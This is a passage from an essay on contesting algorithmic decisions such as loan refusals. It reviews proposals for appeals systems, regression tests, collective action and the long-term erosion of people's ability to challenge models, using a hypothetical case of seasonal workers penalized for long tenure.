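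A flexible model can also learn to approve the 20 people in the saved cases and still refuse the next one. Saving the comparison that exposed the fault is safer. The test would take each seasonal worker's file, change short tenure to long tenure, and fail the model if the score went down. This checks the rule for applicants who have never appealed. Once an appeal has revealed the violation, a lender that can impose a monotonicity constraint or run a solver can rule it out entirely.

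Landau and colleagues similarly recommend that government agencies use realistic cases to test the ways people can challenge a decision, both before a system goes into use and after any significant change. They also recommend keeping records of each version so that agencies can reproduce a challenged decision from the same inputs. Without those records, a reviewer can't tell whether a refusal came from the current model or from a fault that the developers have already fixed.

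### Designs for a whole appeals system

Someone has to be responsible for collecting the appeals, choosing the correction and running the tests. Several groups have proposed ways to organize this work but have done little to test their proposals.

Alfrink and colleagues reviewed research on contestable AI and sorted its recommendations into five features of a system and six practices for the people who develop and run it:

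- **Features:** built-in safeguards against harmful behavior; interactive control over decisions; explanations; requests for human review; and tools that let outsiders scrutinize the system.
- **Practices:** safeguards set before development begins; "agonistic" development, in which affected people debate how the model should represent them; quality assurance during development; quality assurance after deployment; risk mitigation, such as training users; and third-party oversight.

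In the framework by Alfrink and colleagues, corrections to the model belong mainly under quality assurance after deployment, where appeals serve as feedback on the whole decision process. Alfrink and colleagues also criticize existing appeal procedures because they handle each appeal separately, and suggest publishing cases so that people can compare how they were treated. The framework's 11 elements are a useful checklist of what an institution might forget, but a lender that had all of them would still need to decide how many similar appeals should trigger an investigation. Alfrink and colleagues call the framework preliminary and leave testing to later work.

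The recommendations by Landau and colleagues, which followed a January 2024 workshop with US officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates, are more specific about how to respond when a system has problems. Agencies should monitor the number and nature of challenges, treat a high rate as a possible sign of flaws, and have an "off-ramp", a way to stop using the system if people can't effectively contest its decisions. The number of challenges alone would not have helped the seasonal workers, who appealed at the same 5% rate as everyone else, so the agency would have to look at who won and why. Landau and colleagues wanted the federal government to adopt binding standards that built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but Dai and colleagues note that the government has since repealed that order.

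Cohen and colleagues propose that people review a model's decisions only on appeal. They argue that having someone check every output is expensive and can make decisions worse, and that experts should spend their time on disputed cases. They borrow several ideas from the courts. A specialized team could hear all appeals about the same kind of algorithm and consolidate similar cases. Reviewers could defer to the model on questions of pure accuracy, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs attention, but judge questions of fairness for themselves.

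A central team would solve the problem of the ten reviewers who each see only two cases. But Cohen and colleagues also consider ways to limit appeals, including a flat fee and a charge for the losing side. If a fee halved the number of appeals, the lender would hear from only ten of the 400 seasonal workers. Nobody would look at the other 390 files, because under this design a person sees a file only if someone appeals. Cohen and colleagues also suggest free assistants for people who can't afford help, and even payments to people who win. I think those ideas fit better with using appeals to find faults, since each appeal gives the institution information it would otherwise have to pay an auditor to find.

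Dignum and colleagues focus on the argument between the person and the institution. In one example, a lender says an applicant can't have a youth loan because he is over 18. He replies that he qualifies because he is under 25 and unemployed. The lender could then dispute his age by pointing to an identity card that shows he is 26. Each side must answer the other's strongest argument until one runs out of replies. The institution could use the record of the dispute to decide what to correct. If it lost because the age was wrong, it should correct the file, and if it lost because it had overlooked the exception for unemployed people, it should correct how it applies the rule. Dignum and colleagues present this as a concept and don't test it on real appeals.

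Algocate, a framework by Henin and Le Métayer, also has institutions justify decisions by reference to norms. Freiesleben and colleagues object that it needs a complete logical specification of those norms. This is a serious problem for the policy on "unreasonably high" debts, but it matters less for the tenure rule, which is a single inequality.

Dai and colleagues' test has the best evidence of these proposals, but they ran it on past records, not in a working appeals system. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that little direct evidence compares different ways of involving people. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that earlier work on audits by ordinary users consisted mostly of small case studies, in which it was hard to combine the feedback and get anyone to act on it. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes practices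 around AI as so new that researchers can imagine or propose them more easily than observe them.

### When the policy itself is wrong

All of these methods are meant to find decisions that are wrong under the institution's rules. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about explanation and contestation in the public sector. One finding was that neither helps if the policy behind the system is flawed. If an agency explains a harsh rule clearly and applies it correctly on appeal, the person will still lose.

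An institution that studies only successful appeals can miss bad rules. In the Dutch childcare cases, parents lost for years under the courts' all-or-nothing reading of the law, so most of the warning signs were in failed objections. To find such rules, an institution also needs to pool the appeals it rejects and sort them by the argument people made.

The experts distinguished individual from collective contestation, and judicial channels from non-judicial ones such as mediation or an ombudsperson. Aisha can probably get her debt-to-income ratio corrected on her own, with a letter and some payslips. The seasonal workers have a better chance together, because no single file shows the pattern. An ombudsperson could collect their cases cheaply and recommend a change, while a court could order the lender to disclose how the model works, as the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case partly achieved.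 But the judicial route, which one expert described as "lawyering up", takes much longer.

Collective action also spreads the cost. An applicant might not pay an expert thousands of dollars to examine a model over one refused loan, but 400 applicants could share the bill. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recommends class actions and joint advocacy for this reason, along with shared records of past harms and reusable legal and technical tools. Even if one group lost its case, the next group could use its evidence.

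### Will people still object in ten years?

Pooling, regression tests and class actions all depend on people who think a decision might be wrong. Delacroix (2022), in *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems*, argues that we can't assume there will always be such people. A system is interpretable only if somebody can interpret it, and years of social change can affect both the system and the people. What a model has learned may be useless for next year's population. People's ability to question it can also weaken, because practices such as law and medicine depend on a continuing effort to argue over values and demand better ways of doing things.

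The lender's first reviewers remember assessing seasonal workers themselves and may find it odd that the model penalizes experienced ones. Ten years later, their successors have only ever seen the model refuse these workers. They might come to think of experienced seasonal workers as bad risks, and the workers might stop applying. Appeals would then fall to zero, and the lender could easily mistake this for a sign that the problem had gone away.

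Delacroix's argument is philosophical, and she doesn't measure how quickly such a decline happens. She proposes building systems with "ensemble contestability" features, so that people can still contest their outputs in five years' time. More simply, the lender could have reviewers regularly decide some applications without the model, then compare their reasons with its scores. The lender should also review its saved appeals from time to time, because a test that once protected seasonal workers could eventually force it to keep approving loans on terms that no longer make sense.
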